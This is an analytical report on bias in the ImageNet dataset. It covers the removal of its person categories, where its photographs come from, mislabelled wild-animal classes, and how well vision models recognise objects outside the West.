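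Hanna and colleagues find a related assumption in the founders' papers and talks, that everyone sees alike. Fei-Fei Li made the case for object recognition by citing the abilities of small children and a student's description of a picture seen for a fraction of a second. If everyone sees alike, any online worker can replace any other, and a majority vote can settle disagreements. Hanna and colleagues argue that the resulting collection largely reflects "a white, Western, male gaze", in which trout appear as fishing trophies and lobsters as food. Their evidence is texts and examples, which support the point about the founders' assumptions better than the claim about the pictures as a whole.

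### The ImageNet team's review

Yang and colleagues began their review of ImageNet in September 2018, a year before ImageNet Roulette spread widely, and disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. Hanna and colleagues nevertheless describe the clean-up as a response to Roulette. The publicity may have affected the timing of the team's announcement, which came five days after Crawford and Paglen's exhibition opened in Milan.

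For the first stage, twelve graduate students in the researchers' own department read the name and definition of each synset and marked it offensive, sensitive or safe. Offensive synsets, such as slurs and profanity, are insulting in any context. Sensitive ones can offend if misapplied, and the students were told to include nationality, religion, politics and gender in this group, along with unflattering words such as "thief". They were to choose "safe" only if they had no doubts. They marked 438 synsets offensive, 1,155 sensitive and 1,239 safe.

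The twelve students came from four countries, which Yang and colleagues do not name, and included men and women and "a handful of racial groups". All of them were at an American university, and they judged English words. Yang and colleagues cite research in which ratings of offensiveness varied with the rater's gender, race and command of English. The cautious instructions reduce the problem, because wrongly removing an inoffensive word does little harm. But the students could still have marked a word as safe when it insults people in a place none of them knew well.

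In the second stage, Mechanical Turk workers rated the safe synsets for imageability, which psychologists define as "the ease with which the word arouses imagery". The scale ran from 1 (very hard to picture) to 5 (very easy). Yang and colleagues collected ratings for each synset until three in a row fell within one standard deviation of the mean of the earlier ratings, which took 8.8 ratings on average. The median score was 2.60. The researchers set the threshold at 4, which "cashier" (4.20) passed and "bookworm" (3.77) did not.

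| Outcome | Synsets | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |
| Whole person subtree | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

Imageability scores depend on what the raters know. "Cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36. Yang and colleagues see removing unfamiliar words as an advantage, since workers are more likely to mislabel pictures of them. But it is a drawback for a collection meant to cover many cultures, because a social role can fail the test just for being foreign to the raters. A high score doesn't guarantee a good category either. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, although a photograph can show only that someone is female. "Bridegroom" also scored 5, though Yang and colleagues concede that the images it brings to mind are highly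 culturally biased.

They also checked whether a network recognises imageable categories more accurately. Its accuracy was 63.8% on categories that passed the threshold and 53.0% on the others, and the correlation between imageability score and accuracy was weak (0.23). "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, scored only 2.5 for imageability, but the network recognised it 89% of the time because many of its pictures showed old artefacts instead of people.

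### Who appears in the photographs

Yang and colleagues then examined 100 random photographs from each of 139 synsets that had passed both stages. They chose the three characteristics protected by US anti-discrimination law that they considered visible: skin colour, gender and age. The law also protects national origin, but they judged that a photograph cannot show it, so their results do not show where the people came from. On average, workers marked dark skin in 6.2% of cases. The figure was 66.4% for "rapper" and 34.5% for "basketball player". It was also high for "first lady" (51.9%), because most of those pictures showed Michelle Obama.

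Before that, Dulhanty and Wong (2019), in *Auditing ImageNet*, had used software to estimate the age and gender of every face it could detect. It classed 41.6% of the faces in ImageNet-1K and 31.1% of those in the person subtree as female, and put only 1.7% of the ImageNet-1K faces above the age of 60. The software was itself biased. In a test on photographs of parliamentarians, it classified every man's gender correctly but did so for only 69% of darker-skinned women. If it made errors at the same rates on ImageNet, women would make up about 50% of the faces in ImageNet-1K and 37% in the person subtree. Error rates from a second test imply 44% and 31%. The shortage of women in the person subtree therefore looks real, while the imbalance in ImageNet-1K could be small. However, Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, used different software that classed only 27% of the people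 in ImageNet-1K as women, so such figures are clearly rough.

Dulhanty and Wong's list of the categories with the most male faces partly supports the remark about trout. It includes barracouta, gar, tench and sturgeon, presumably because anglers pose with their catch.

Yang and colleagues proposed an online tool to correct imbalances by removing photographs of over-represented groups until a synset matched the distribution a user had chosen. It would balance one characteristic at a time, since balancing two would leave too few pictures. There were enough photographs to balance gender in 131 synsets, skin colour in 117 and age in 81. The team decided not to publish the annotations, because a wrong guess about someone's gender or skin colour could distress that person, so other researchers cannot use them to compare a model's error rates between groups.

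Balancing a category may also fail to correct what a model learns from it. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017) introduced a way to find the images that a model treats as most typical of a category. According to Dulhanty and Wong, the most typical images for "basketball" showed Black people, although the category's photographs were fairly balanced by race. Stock and Cisse suspected that the cause was a lack of Black people in other categories, which rebalancing "basketball" would not have changed.

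### Repair or rejection

The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Yang and colleagues write that a "safe" label is only one that isn't offensive, and that inferring it from a picture may still be impossible or unethical. They want people to judge each use separately, and give the example of identifying swimmers for safety monitoring. Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removal as a first step.

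Crawford later returned to the 158 remaining categories with Luccioni in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (2024). They found that the categories included "friend" and "stranger", relationships that a photograph of one person cannot show. Everyone pictured in the "president" category was a president of the United States. They call the underlying mistake automated essentialism, the belief that a person's identity is a fixed trait that a program can read from an image.

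This objection is convincing for "stranger" and for most labels of character or ancestry. It is weaker for "skier", since a program can detect skis and snow without assuming anything about who the person is. Yang and colleagues raise the possibility of replacing "basketball player" with a label for a person interacting with a basketball, which would describe the scene rather than the person's identity. That would answer much of the charge of essentialism, but not the complaint that nobody asked the people in the photographs for consent.

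Crawford and Paglen's broader claim, that all classification is political, is less useful for deciding what to keep. It applies as much to "apple", which they accept is a fairly uncontroversial category, as to "snob". Choosing which labels to keep requires criteria, and the ImageNet team at least published its own. The team used them to remove 94% of the person subtree, which is close to what the critics wanted. Crawford and Paglen also see a danger in deletion, because systems trained on the old pictures remain in use, and researchers who cannot inspect the data cannot trace the sources of those systems' biases.

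### What changed in practice

ImageNet (2021) announced the cleaned version of the full dataset in March of that year. The announcement lists 2,702 removed synsets, but the totals before and after (21,841 and 19,167) differ by 2,674, which matches the review. The removal was incomplete because some photographs had several labels. Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 images from the deleted categories still in the dataset under other labels.

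The clean-up left ImageNet-1K unchanged because its only three person categories had passed both stages. But many photographs in its other categories also contain people. Prabhu and Birhane's software detected people in 83,436 images, about 6% of the training and validation sets. The ImageNet team later did its own count, with human checks, and found faces in 17% of the dataset. Prabhu and Birhane also confirmed by hand 62 pornographic or voyeuristic pictures in categories for swimwear, underwear and miniskirts. They could easily identify women in such categories by name using reverse image search. The ImageNet team has since released a version of ImageNet-1K with blurred faces, which reduces models' accuracy only a little.

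Other image collections had also taken their labels from WordNet. Prabhu and Birhane found slurs among the labels of Tiny Images, a set of 79 million pictures, and its creators withdrew it after the press covered their audit. At least 315 of the 1,593 synsets that Yang and colleagues had marked unsafe were also in a dataset from the Chinese company Tencent.

Older copies of ImageNet-21K still circulate on file-sharing sites and inside companies. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 models pretrained on some version of the dataset, all from a popular public library. Only one used the cleaned release, although 20 of the models were newer than that release. Another 24 used the 2011 original, and 38 used versions kept by Google or Microsoft that still had the old person categories. After fine-tuning, such a model no longer outputs those labels, but Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* warns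 that the biases persist and could affect uses such as predictive policing. That is plausible, but Luccioni and Crawford did not test whether the deleted categories had changed the models' behaviour.

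## Where do the photographs come from?

ImageNet does not list the country each photograph came from, and researchers have been able to infer it for only part of the collection. Nearly half of the photographs in that part came from the United States, and very few came from China or India. Flickr, a photo-sharing site that supplied some of ImageNet's pictures, has a similar imbalance. It is therefore fairly certain that ImageNet as a whole is skewed toward the United States, but not by how much.

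### Counting photographs by country

In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues used associated text and information about web addresses to infer the country of as many images as they could in the full 2011 release of ImageNet. They did the same for Open Images, a 2016 collection of about 9 million photographs.

| | ImageNet (2011 release) | Open Images |
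|---|---|---|
| United States | about 45% | over 32% |
| China | 1% | 1% |
| India | 2.1% | 2% |
| Images with a known country | not given, but a lower share than for Open Images | about 2 million of 9 million |

In Open Images, 60% of the photographs with a known location came from six countries in North America and Europe. Shankar and colleagues had expected some skew but were surprised by its size.

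The percentages describe only the located images, and most images have no known country. Suppose the method located 20% of ImageNet, slightly less than the 22% for Open Images. The American photographs it found would then make up 9% of the collection (45% of 20%). The remaining 80% could contain no American photographs or only American photographs, so the true American share could be anywhere between 9% and 89%. Neither extreme is plausible, but a narrower estimate requires assuming that the located photographs are typical of the rest. Shankar and colleagues accept that their sample may not be uniform, but consider errors unlikely to change the larger trends. That seems reasonable for the contrast between the United States and India, but the 45% could still be off by more than a few points.

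Text is also an unreliable guide to location. In *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) searched Flickr for "Chad" and checked the coordinates attached to the results. Only 5% of the photographs came from Chad and 55% came from the United States, presumably because Chad is also an English first name. Shankar and colleagues' method would have missed many American photographs if it used national web domains such as ".in", since most American sites use ".com".

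### Comparing image shares with population

The table shows the imbalance by dividing a country's share of the located images by its share of the world's population. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. The populations are mid-2011 figures from the Population Reference Bureau's *2011 World Population Data Sheet* (2011). A second ratio uses internet users instead of population, with figures from the company Net Applications that MarkJ (2011) reported on the trade site ISPreview.

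| Country | Share of located images | Share of world population | Ratio | Share of internet users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 45% | 4.5% | 10.1 | 13.5% | 3.3 |
| India | 2.1% | 17.8% | 0.12 | 3.4% | 0.62 |
| China | 1% | 19.3% | 0.05 | 21.4% | 0.05 |

The United States had about ten times as many photographs with a known location as it would have if they were distributed in proportion to population, while India had about an eighth as many and China about a twentieth. Per inhabitant, the United States had about 85 times as many as India and nearly 200 times as many as China. The figure for China could be anywhere from 130 to 390, because its 1% share of these photographs is a rounded number.

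Comparing countries by internet users instead of population removes much of India's shortfall but none of China's. Few Indians were online in 2011, so few could post photographs, but China already had more internet users than any other country. The user counts are uncertain. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Internet Population and Penetration* put China at over half a billion users, not 389 million, and ranked India ahead of Japan, whereas Net Applications had ranked India well behind. If India had as many users as Net Applications gave Japan, its ratio would be about 0.4.

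Even a small percentage of ImageNet can amount to many photographs. If the percentages held for all 14.2 million images, ImageNet would contain about 140,000 photographs from China and 300,000 from India. Spread evenly over the 21,841 categories, that would be 6 or 7 Chinese and 14 Indian photographs per category, against more than 290 American ones. They are unlikely to be spread evenly, so there could be many photographs of elephants from India and none of stoves. The percentages apply to the full collection and not to ImageNet-1K, for which Shankar and colleagues give no separate count.

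### Who posts photographs on Flickr

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) mapped ImageNet's Flickr photographs using location data from the site. They did the same for Open Images and for COCO, another widely used collection. All three had far too few photographs from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to population. The maps agree with Shankar and colleagues' counts, but the two studies aren't fully independent because they probably used some of the same location data.

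The maps also leave out photographs from other sites. ImageNet (2011) described that year's validation and test images as "collected from flickr and other search engines", and Luccioni and Crawford note that the team never specified which search engines. So where Flickr's photographs were taken can explain some of ImageNet's geography, but it is unclear how much.

Flickr's geographic coverage was certainly uneven when the team was collecting images. In *Mapping Flickr*, Graham, Hale and Stephens plotted the site's geotagged photographs (those with coordinates attached). According to the Oxford Internet Institute, which published the map, they made the count on 1 April 2011, when Flickr had over five billion images. The photographs densely covered Western Europe, North America and East Asia, but not the crowded coast of West Africa. A second map from the Institute, also called *Mapping Flickr*,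 compared each country's total with that of the United States. Only five African countries had more than 0.1% of the US total.

Wealth and internet access account for much of this pattern, but Graham and colleagues also mention censorship in Iran and the popularity of rival services in China. These services may explain why China's ratio is so low even per internet user. Many Chinese people were posting photographs, but on sites that an American team searching mostly in English was less likely to reach.

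A few enthusiasts can also strongly influence what a country looks like online. *Field Studies with Multimedia Big Data* (2017) describes YFCC100M, a public set of about 100 million Flickr items, as biased toward the United States and toward users who contribute far more than others.

Maps of geotagged photographs may exaggerate the differences between countries. *100,000,000 geotagged photos (plus)* (Champ, 2009), a February post on Flickr's blog, reported that only about one photograph in 30 had location data. That share also varies by country. Naggita and colleagues compared Switzerland with Sierra Leone, which has a similar population, and found 18 times as many geotagged photographs for Switzerland (129,518 against 7,303). But when they counted every photograph that a search for the country's name returned, the difference was only tenfold, because people had geotagged 24% of the Swiss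 results and 14% of the Sierra Leonean ones. Some of the photographs in the larger count may come from elsewhere, though, as with Chad.

### Visitors and residents

A photograph from Freetown may be the work of someone who lives there or of a tourist, and the two may point their cameras at different things. Naggita and colleagues examined this in a study of 1.5 million geotagged photographs from Africa. For four African countries and four European ones with similar populations, they drew 2,000 photographs each and compared each photograph's location with the home that the photographer gave on Flickr. They reported how many more photographs foreigners took than locals. Converted into shares, the results for three of the pairs are:

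| African country | Taken by foreigners | European country | Taken by foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 73% | Switzerland | 41% |
| Central African Republic | 79% | Finland | 34% |
| Djibouti | 81% | Cyprus | 34% |

In the full set of photographs, the foreign share rose to 81% for Sierra Leone and 58% for Switzerland. So locals may not take most of the pictures of rich countries, but the difference between the two groups of countries remains.

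The method may overstate the share of photographs taken by foreigners in every country. The researchers found the photographs by searching for the country's name, and a visitor has more reason than a resident to write "Sierra Leone" under a picture. The method also counts an emigrant visiting home as a foreigner. Neither problem obviously explains why the foreign share is about twice as high in African countries as in European ones.

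It is less certain whether visitors' pictures look different from locals'. Naggita and colleagues warn of "othering", the portrayal of Africans as exotic outsiders, but the content they measured was much the same in Africa and Europe. About 78% of the African photographs and 79% of the European ones showed the outdoors, and 90% of both showed public places. *REVISE* (2020), which presents a tool for finding biases in image collections, tried to separate tourists from locals in YFCC100M by language and tags. It found that many countries with few photographs also had few by locals, but it found no notable visual difference between the two groups' pictures. These tests are crude, however, and could miss a difference such as every visitor photographing the same market.

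Because there are so few indoor pictures, a team searching Flickr for household objects would find very little from Sierra Leone, even if it searched in the right languages and ignored the ranking of results. If a tenth of the country's geotagged photographs showed private homes, there would be only about 730 pictures to represent every kind of household object, from stoves and beds to soap dishes.

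### How English selects the pictures

DeVries and colleagues argue that language is itself a cause of the skew. The makers of most image collections start with a list of words in English, the "base language", and search for pictures tagged with those words. These searches miss photographs from Delhi that have only Hindi tags, however many exist. The search language can also change how a concept looks in the results, because an Indian wedding looks different from an American one.

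To illustrate this, the researchers searched Flickr for the same nouns in English and Hindi. They printed four or five results in each language for "wedding" and "spices", and the pictures look different. But they selected these 17 photographs themselves and gave no count of how often the results differed. One of the Hindi "spices" pictures is credited to a school at the University of Michigan, so a Hindi search does not always lead to an Indian photographer. Their account also fits ImageNet only partly, because the ImageNet team translated its queries into several other languages.

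Search engines strengthen the effect of language, as *Dataset Diversity* (Mandal, Leavy and Little, 2021) explains. They match a query to the text around a picture, so the English query "Farmers in Thailand" mostly returns pictures from English-language sites. They also adapt results to the user's location, which they infer from the internet address. For each of nine regions, the researchers searched Google for five occupations in a local language, through a connection that appeared to come from that region. Searching for "CEO" in Arabic from the United Arab Emirates returned pictures of visibly different people than searching in English from Britain. Language and location changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. But if the engines of 2008 already adapted results to location, even a Chinese query sent from Princeton could have returned pictures chosen for users in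 America.

The same tag can also mean different things in different places. *REVISE* found that in YFCC100M, "dish" tended to mean food in Eastern Asia, and more often meant a plate or a satellite dish elsewhere. An image search for "dish" would mix these meanings in proportions that depend on who posts the most pictures.

Naggita and colleagues found no correlation between a country's official languages and its number of geotagged photographs, so African countries where English is official had no clear advantage. If visitors take most of the pictures, the residents' language should have little effect on the total, so this result doesn't show whether searching in another language would bring up different photographs.

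### Newer collections from the web

Collections of captioned web images, which developers use to train models on pictures and text together, provide better evidence about language. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) examined three of these collections, Re-LAION, DataComp1B and Conceptual Captions. They chose 20 common things, such as houses, cars, kitchens and flags, and sampled up to a million English captions for each. A language model picked out any place name in the caption, looked up similar names in a geographical database and assigned a country. On 5,000 captions the researchers had labelled by hand, 91% of the model's answers were right, and it found 93% of the labelled countries. A separate program removed pictures that did not show the chosen thing.

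Of the samples with a known location, 48.0% came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, 3.8% from Africa and 1.8% from South America. Twelve countries ranked in the top 15 of all three collections, even though Conceptual Captions came from a different web crawl than the other two.

The places mentioned in Re-LAION's captions varied with the language. South America accounted for 1.8% of the English captions but 26.4% of the Spanish ones, and Japan came first among the Japanese captions. These figures support DeVries and colleagues' argument much better than 17 photographs from Flickr do, though they concern the places that captions mention, and Europe still led the Spanish captions with 40.9%.

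Representation also correlated strongly with total GDP, at 0.82 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Basu and colleagues conclude that wealthier countries appear more often, but in Re-LAION the correlation was only 0.22 with GDP per person and 0.26 with population. The size of a country's economy therefore seems to matter more than how rich its inhabitants are. The amount of online commerce may be part of the reason, since several of the captions printed in the paper are advertisements, including one for a hire car in Vadodara. The United States also leads on both total GDP and representation, which may account for some of the correlation between them. For houses, the correlation with total GDP was weak (0.28).

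The 48.0% and ImageNet's 45% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that little has changed, or that things have improved because the new figure covers three countries. Metadata such as coordinates show where someone took a photograph, and a web address may show where its publisher is. A caption names a place connected with the picture, which may not be where it was taken. Basu and colleagues give "Wooden Framed HOME American Flag" as an example of a caption with a location, but the flag could have been photographed in a warehouse in Shenzhen.

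The two counts also differ in what data they are missing. Between 55% and 58% of the English captions had no identifiable location, and the share varied widely by subject. In Re-LAION, it was 17% for hotels but 83% for kitchens, so the kitchen figures come from a small minority of captions whose writers had some reason to mention a place. The new count covers 20 everyday things, while ImageNet's covers thousands of categories, many of them animals. A fair comparison would apply one method to the same categories in both collections.

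### What a fair distribution would be

Calling a collection skewed implies some idea of the right distribution. The ratios above and DeVries and colleagues' maps use population as the standard, which treats every person as equally worth representing. This is a sensible default, but a strictly proportional collection could leave out dozens of small countries. Lesotho, for example, had 2.2 million of the world's 7 billion people in 2011, so its share of a thousand photographs of stoves would be about a third of one photograph.

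Another standard is to compare the photographs with where the objects are. A country with no coast should supply few photographs of beaches, however many people live there. Basu and colleagues applied this standard to eight of their 20 things, using figures such as the number of households and the length of roads. They called a country over-represented if its share of the pictures was at least 1.5 times its share of the real things, and under-represented if its share of the pictures was less than two-thirds of its share of the real things. In Re-LAION, 47.5% of countries were under-represented for houses, 47.1% for cars and 23.9% for roads. The United States was consistently over-represented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often under-represented. Some of the real-world figures are only rough estimates of where the objects are. For mountains, the source appears to be a list of countries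 by average elevation, which would rank a high plateau above a low country with steep peaks.

Some differences between countries' photographs look like bias but may reflect how common an object is in each country. *REVISE* found the tag "mosque" 30 times as often among Iran's tags as among other countries' tags, and points out that Iran may simply have more mosques. But the same reasoning would justify having few pictures of cars from countries where few people own one, even though a program that recognises cars should work there too.

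The intended use often determines which photographs a dataset needs. A company building an app for kitchens in Nairobi needs photographs of kitchens in Nairobi, not a sample of the world's kitchens. Shankar and colleagues defend ImageNet's makers on similar grounds, saying that the makers built an academic benchmark and that the trouble began when others adopted it for different purposes. But engineers use ImageNet to pretrain models for almost anything, so there is no single use to match. There is then a good argument for including more photographs from poorly covered places than their share of the world's population or possessions would justify, since a model may need a minimum number of examples to learn what a stove looks like there.

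Even a fair number of photographs may not show much of a country's life. Basu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. For a set of *N* images, they recorded the similarity of every pair in a table, divided each entry by *N* and calculated the table's eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. The score, exp(−Σ λ log λ), is 1 if all the images are identical and *N* if they have nothing in common. In Re-LAION, the correlation between a country's number of images and their variety was only moderate, averaging 0.54. Norway had more images than Mexico but less variety, and many of its images showed mountains, scenic views and bridges. The similarities came from CLIP, a model trained on web images and captions, so the scores could be too low for places whose images CLIP has not learned to tell apart.

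## What do the wild-animal classes show about geographic bias?

It is easier to tell where a photograph was taken if it shows a wild animal than if it shows a stove, because most wild species live only in certain parts of the world. An expert who recognises the species can often infer the region even if the photograph has no location data. Wild animals make up 27% of ImageNet-1K's categories, which is enough to test both the category list and the photographs for geographic bias.

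### How experts checked the animals

*Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022) examined all 269 categories of living wild animals in ImageNet-1K. It left out 127 domestic breeds, which people have taken around the world, and two extinct animals, the trilobite and the triceratops. The validation set has 50 photographs for each category, or 13,450 in total.

ImageNet's makers had consulted no wildlife experts. Luccioni and Rolnick recruited 20, all with at least graduate-level training. For each category, the experts judged whether the name clearly defined a species or group of species, covered a single species, and overlapped with another category on the list. For each photograph, they judged whether the label matched the animal. They also flagged photographs that included people or other animals, showed toys or drawings of animals, were collages, or were too blurry for the animal to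 be identified.

Up to three experts checked each group of animals independently, and the majority answer counted. A tie counted as a correct label, so the error rates may be slightly low. Two of the experts also tried to name the exact species in every bird photograph and succeeded for 86.8%.

### Which animals have a category

Of the 57 bird categories, 25 cover a single species. Fifteen of those species (60%) occur in the United States and twelve (48%) in Europe; at least two occur in both. Only 8.4% of the world's bird species occur in the United States and 5.0% in Europe, so a random draw of 25 species would include about two found in the United States and one found in Europe. There are about sixty species of eagle, many important to the cultures of their regions, but only the bald eagle, the national bird of the United States, has its own category.

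Counting species is a demanding standard, because many tropical birds live in small areas where few people see them. A list of the birds people see most often would include fewer of these and more of the widespread ones. But such a list would hardly justify the American share, since the United States has less than 5% of the world's people.

Luccioni and Rolnick distinguish this geographic bias from a cultural one, a preference for animals that people find important. ImageNet-1K has 93 categories of mammals and 27 of insects, although scientists know of about six thousand mammal species and a million insect species. Many cultures might share a preference for mammals, but the choice of insects looks more local. The only insect category that covers a single species is the monarch, probably the best-known butterfly in the United States.

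The experts found 11.5% of the categories unclear and 11.9% overlapping with others. Some of the confusion comes from differences between British and American English. One expert explained that a katydid, a relative of the grasshopper, can be called a "bush-cricket" in Britain, so whether its picture belongs under "cricket" depends partly on which English the category uses. Similarly, Kisel and colleagues note that the British use "weasel" for the least weasel and a few similar species, while Americans may use it for the whole family, including minks and polecats, which have their own categories.

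### Which animals the photographs show

The other 32 bird categories cover several species each, so the photographs could favour one region even if every label were right. "Jay" is the clearest case. All 50 of its photographs show jays, but 31 (62%) show the blue jay, which lives only in the United States and Canada and is one of 49 species of jay. A check for wrong labels would miss this bias. WordNet's definition may have contributed to it, since it describes a jay as a crested, largely blue bird, while the common jay of Europe is mostly pinkish brown. Luccioni and Rolnick expect a model trained on such pictures to do poorly on other jays, but they did not test one.

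On average, 52% of the photographs in these 32 categories show species that occur in the United States. That figure is close to the 45% American share among ImageNet's located photographs, but it is based on where species live rather than where the photographs were taken. Many of the cranes and macaws appear to be in zoos or kept as pets, so a photograph of a South American macaw may come from Ohio. Conversely, the great egret is found on several continents, and a photograph of one in Kenya would still count toward the 52%.

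Luccioni and Rolnick blame Google Image Search for the skew, particularly its results for English queries, although ImageNet's makers said the validation photographs came from Flickr and other search engines that they did not name. English queries are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Volunteers upload wildlife photographs to the website iNaturalist and identify the species, so its collection does not depend on search queries. Yet *Efficient Mixture of Geographical Species for On Device Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) describes iNaturalist's images as biased toward richer countries, with too few from species-rich parts of Africa, South America and Asia. Some of the American lean in ImageNet may therefore reflect who has the time and equipment to photograph animals.

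The pictures of fish have a different bias. In five categories (tench, barracouta, coho salmon, sturgeon and gar), 61.6% of the photographs include people, often an angler holding up the catch, compared with about 8% in the other eleven fish categories. This supports Hanna and colleagues' remark about fish as trophies, but only for some species. The figures also don't show where the anglers live, since people pose with their catch in many countries.

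All these figures come from the validation set, which has only 50 pictures per category, so a few sources can dominate a category. Kisel and colleagues found that 34 of the 50 validation photographs for "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires, while the training photographs show a much wider range of buildings. The blue jay figure for the training pictures could therefore be well above or below 62%. The average over 32 categories is more reliable than the figure for any one of them.

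### Which labelling errors come from geography

The experts judged 12.3% of the labels wrong. Birds had the lowest error rate, at 7%, and reptiles the highest, at 27%. Sixteen of the 269 categories had at least half their labels wrong, including five with at least 90% wrong. *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (2017) cites an earlier study, which looked only at birds, for error rates of up to 4% in some of ImageNet's finer categories.

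Geography is only one of the causes that Luccioni and Rolnick propose. The table gives some of their examples.

| Category | Labels wrong | What the wrong photographs mostly show | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| black-footed ferret | 98% | domestic ferrets | the wild species is rare |
| kit fox | 92% | young foxes of other species | "kit" also means a young fox |
| goldfinch | 90% | American goldfinches | different birds share a name |
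| centipede | 60% | millipedes and caterpillars | inexperience |
| leaf beetle | 52% | other beetles on leaves | voters misread the name |
| crane | 22% | herons and egrets | inexperience |

The goldfinch is the best example of a geographic error. Its WordNet synset includes *Carduelis carduelis*, the Latin name of a red-faced bird of Europe, Africa and Asia. But 45 of the 50 photographs are wrong, and most of those show *Spinus tristis*, an American species whose male is bright yellow in summer. The American bird has its own synset, which also lists "goldfinch" as a synonym. The English word alone therefore doesn't specify which bird is meant, and a search engine will tend to return the one that appears on more English-language pages.

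Two later steps could have corrected this. The ImageNet team also searched in other languages, and the Italian name *cardellino* normally means the European bird, but either those searches supplied few pictures for this category or the voters rejected them. The voters could also have read the definition, which mentions a crimson face. But they only had to say whether each picture showed a goldfinch, and those who had learned the word in the United States would have accepted the yellow American bird, confirming the search engine's mistake. The label is wrong only because the synset specifies the European species.

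Geography explains little of the black-footed ferret's error rate. The ferret is a wild North American species, so a preference for American animals should have lowered that rate. But it is endangered and active at night, so few people photograph it, while pet ferrets are common. The synset also lists plain "ferret" as a synonym. Luccioni and Rolnick's table implies that only one of the 50 pictures is correct, though their text says two. Another expert, who relabeled the category for Kisel and colleagues, also found just one correct picture and identified 80% of the pictures as domestic ferrets.

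The four categories with the highest error rates (black-footed ferret, rock crab, tailed frog and kit fox) are all North American species. An animal could be listed because American English has a name for it and still have almost no correct photographs, so the bias in the list and the errors in the photographs are separate problems.

Luccioni and Rolnick think inexperience is probably the largest cause of error, but they did not count how many errors each cause produced. Their closest measure of the role of geography is that 71% of the misidentified birds belong to species that occur in the United States. An error rate of 7% means about 200 wrong bird photographs, with 45 of them in the goldfinch category, so that category strongly affects the result. Even if all 45 showed American goldfinches, though, about 63% of the remaining errors would still involve birds that occur in the United States.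 The pattern therefore does not depend on one category, but it does include widespread birds such as the great egret, which voters probably mistook for a crane because the two look alike. Nobody has made a similar count for the other animals, because the experts identified species picture by picture only for birds.

### What later relabelling found

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole ImageNet-1K validation set and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. This is almost the same as the rate for wild animals, so a high error rate alone is not evidence of geographic bias. But the comparison is rough, because their seven annotators were not wildlife experts and may have missed many mislabelled animals. All seven had a European background, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected how the annotators interpreted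 some concepts.

One of their corrections shows how hard it can be to tell whether geography or inexperience caused an error. A snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper turned out to be a sidewinder, a rattlesnake from the deserts of North America. The two species evolved separately but look nearly identical to non-experts. The annotators identified the snake through a reverse image search, which led to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Voters could have made this mistake anywhere, but they would have had more chances to make it if the search for images returned more American pictures.

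Kisel, Volkov and colleagues had earlier relabelled 625 categories in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), but left out most wildlife because it was too difficult for non-experts to label. For the weasel family, they used the expert's labels to test whether models had learned ImageNet's mistakes. On 47 photographs whose original labels were wrong, three classifiers trained on ImageNet labels agreed with the expert 55% to 57% of the time, while three models trained on web images and captions did so 81% to 89% of the time. On the 112 photographs whose labels were right, the two groups scored about the same. This suggests that the classifiers had learned some of the errors, although 47 photographs is a small sample and the models differ in other ways.

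The researchers also renamed "black-footed ferret" to "domestic ferret", because that is what most of the pictures show. Renaming corrects many labels with little work, but here it removed the wild species from the list. Renaming the goldfinch category would also make its labels more accurate, but it would replace a bird of Europe, Africa and Asia with an American one. Keeping the original species would require new photographs. Luccioni and Rolnick reach a similar conclusion about the dataset as a whole, since many of the mislabelled animals belong to species that have no category in ImageNet-1K.

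## Do vision models recognise objects less well outside the West?

Most studies have found that they do. Vision models name household objects less accurately in Africa than in Europe, and in poor homes than in rich ones. The difference ranges from about 5 to almost 40 percentage points, depending on the photographs, the models and especially what counts as a correct answer. Accuracy does not divide simply between the West and everywhere else. Several of the best-known results are for models trained on other data as well as ImageNet, or on other data alone.

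### Bridegrooms from Hyderabad

An early test used ImageNet-1K's "groom" category. Shankar and colleagues asked paid workers in Hyderabad, India, to search the web for pictures that matched a label and came from a community they identified with. The researchers checked some of the results for "groom, bridegroom", and the pictures appeared to show Indian wedding traditions. But the workers struggled to find pictures from their own community for "infielder", a position in baseball, or for "Captain America".

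The researchers gave the pictures to Inception V3, a network trained on ImageNet-1K that assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories. The log-likelihood of "groom" is the logarithm of that category's probability, so it is 0 at 100%, about −0.7 at 50% and −4.6 at 1%. The pictures from Hyderabad had much lower log-likelihoods than the grooms in ImageNet's own test data. A second network, trained on Open Images, also did worse on them. Shankar and colleagues published these results as curves, without an accuracy figure or the number of pictures, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

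The ImageNet network often labelled the Indian grooms "chain mail", a kind of armour, and sometimes "cloth", "academic gown" or "vestment". To check whether the grooms' clothes caused these errors, the researchers made saliency maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer. Every map they looked at highlighted the man's face and not his clothes. This result is hard to interpret without maps for grooms that the network recognised. If those maps also highlighted faces, the network may rely on faces for all pictures of grooms.

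Another weakness of comparing the Hyderabad pictures with ImageNet's test data is that people chose the two sets in different ways, and a classifier often does worse on pictures gathered in a new way. A fairer test would use one method for every country. Shankar and colleagues did this for 15 countries, using web photographs with an inferred location, but they reported results only for the network trained on Open Images, so this part of the study is not evidence about ImageNet. The network recognised grooms from the United States and Australia more consistently than grooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan, but it did about equally well across countries for some other labels. An image classifier had helped to select the photographs, so the test probably left out many that were hard to recognise, and the true differences may be larger.

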